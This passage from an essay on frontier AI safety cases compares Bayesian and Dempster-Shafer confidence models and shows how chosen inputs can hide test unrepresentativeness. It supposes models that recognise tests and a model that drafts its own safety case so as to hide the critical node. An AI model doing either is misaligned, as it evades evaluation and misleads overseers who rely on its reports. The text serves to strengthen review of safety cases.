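|---|---|---|
| Tests representative | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Each leg, tests representative | 0.85 | 0.95 |
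| Inability leg, tests not representative | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Safeguards leg, tests not representative | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Representativeness has a mass of 0.60 on "true", 0.05 on "false" and 0.35 on "unknown". The legs support the top claim to a degree of 1 − 0.15² = 0.9775 if the tests are representative and 1 − 0.90² = 0.19 if they are not. For the unknown part, the claim counts as supported only if it has support in both cases, so

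belief = 0.60 × 0.9775 + 0.05 × 0.19 + 0.35 × 0.9775 × 0.19 = 0.66.

The corresponding calculation for disbelief gives a plausibility of 0.995. An interval from 0.66 to 0.995 describes such evidence more fairly than 0.961 does.

Pinching the inputs to their values in the first network shows which ones cause the interval's width. Fixing representativeness at 0.9 narrows the interval by 72%, and fixing how the legs perform without representative tests narrows it by 63%. Most additional testing would settle how the legs perform with representative tests, but fixing that narrows the interval by only 4%.

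A Bayesian network gives almost the same answer as Dempster-Shafer theory if the analyst uses the same ranges. Confidence is 0.66 with all five inputs at their lowest values and 0.995 with all five at their highest. The choice of theory therefore matters less here than the choice between a single figure and an interval. Dempster-Shafer theory has the advantage of requiring the analyst to decide how much is unknown, whereas a Bayesian analyst can enter 0.9 without considering this. It also suits reviewers unwilling to state a probability.

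However, the Dempster-Shafer model needs ten numbers where the Bayesian network with single values needs five. It also makes it easy to treat the two legs as independent sources and combine them with Dempster's rule, which would lose the shared condition, as in the tree. For a frontier AI safety case, a Bayesian network with ranges seems the better choice. It represents the shared condition directly, it can lower confidence in the tests when a model misbehaves in use, and its sensitivity analysis methods are better established. Hobbs and colleagues' search for shared people and equipment could accompany either kind of model.

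### Who supplies the numbers and who checks them

In conventional engineering, domain experts typically fill in the first probability tables using fault trees and risk analysis, as *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes. A fault tree traces a failure back to combinations of component faults, but nobody can draw one for the inside of a large language model. The people who trained and tested the model are therefore best placed to estimate the inputs, but they also have the most to gain from a high overall confidence figure.

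OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines also advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. A record of whether models recognise tests would be a useful input for the representativeness node, although the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that a model needs a safety review to advance to each new stage, which would be a natural time to recalculate.

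The reviewers in this scheme are insiders. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, reports that several senior managers would examine each safety case and that any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would be responsible for the safety case and any incidents, and their performance reviews would take this into account. That gives them a reason to be careful, but it may also give them a reason to prefer a case that looks strong, unless the reviews reward finding weaknesses.

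Outsiders can check only what the developer lets them see. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR understood this review as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions because of it. But it warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

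Outsiders may be unable to verify some inputs. OpenAI has proposed capability limits at which companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate. The limits are based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, notes that OpenAI's published values come from internal code that third parties cannot check. OpenAI's chief scientist also accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning.

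A developer who wanted to hide the critical node in the invented network would have several ways to do it.

| Change | Confidence | Slope, representativeness | Slope, each leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Leave out the shared node | 0.979 | none | 0.15 and 0.14 |
| Raise both legs to 0.8 when tests are not representative | 0.987 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Raise representativeness to 0.99 | 0.987 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

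A reviewer who asks about shared conditions will notice that the node has been left out. The third row is harder to catch. The two entries it changes have the smallest slopes in the network, 0.06 and 0.05, so a reviewer who examines only the entries with large slopes will skip them, but raising them moves representativeness from first place to last. The fourth change leaves the slope alone but cuts the share of doubt due to unrepresentative tests from 77% to 23%, so it makes representativeness look less important if the developer also chooses which measure to report. Giving representativeness a narrow range would also make it look less important. If it varies only from 0.89 to 0.91 and each leg varies from 0.85 to 0.95, representativeness has the shortest bar in a tornado diagram.

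All of this can happen in good faith. A team that believes in its tests will think the legs would mostly hold even if the tests were flawed, and will enter 0.8.

The simplest defence is to ask what the confidence in the top claim would be if the shared condition failed. That confidence is 0.70 in the original network and 0.96 in the third row. Few people would say they were 96% sure that a model was safe after learning that its tests were unrepresentative. A reviewer can also set both entries to zero, which gives 0.891, and ask the developer to justify any confidence above that. Working on the cyber example, Barrett and colleagues found no standard guidelines for assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases. Any future guidelines could require this calculation, and could also require developers to choose a structure before the test results arrive and to publish the full tables.

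DeepMind's reviewers recommend that outsiders decide which parts of a case are weakest before they see the developer's assessment, to avoid being anchored by it. Their review took six people about four person-months, with little help from the developer. This is slow compared with the pace of model releases, and they leave open whether a faster review is possible. They spent most of that time understanding the argument and looking for flaws, work that a numerical model would not have replaced. An outside team could examine a five-number network in an afternoon if the developer had disclosed what the numbers represent.

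Another difficulty is that AI systems now help write assurance documents. In their August 2026 work on understanding, Barrett and colleagues warn that generated material can look coherent even when no one understands it, and that pressure to move quickly reduces scrutiny. They also list attacks on the assurance process as a possible route to harm. A model that drafts its own safety case might select entries that hide the case's critical node. Bloomfield and Rushby recall an older example of a hidden risk. Before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, engineers had serious concerns about the O-ring seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

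Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker should have to show an ability to explain, predict, challenge and revise the safety argument. They have devised tests of this ability but not yet tried them. Sensitivity analysis would supply a good question for such a test, which is how far confidence would fall if the safety case's own tests were unrepresentative. The decision-maker could be asked to predict this before seeing the results, and someone who had seen only the 0.961 figure would have no basis for an answer.
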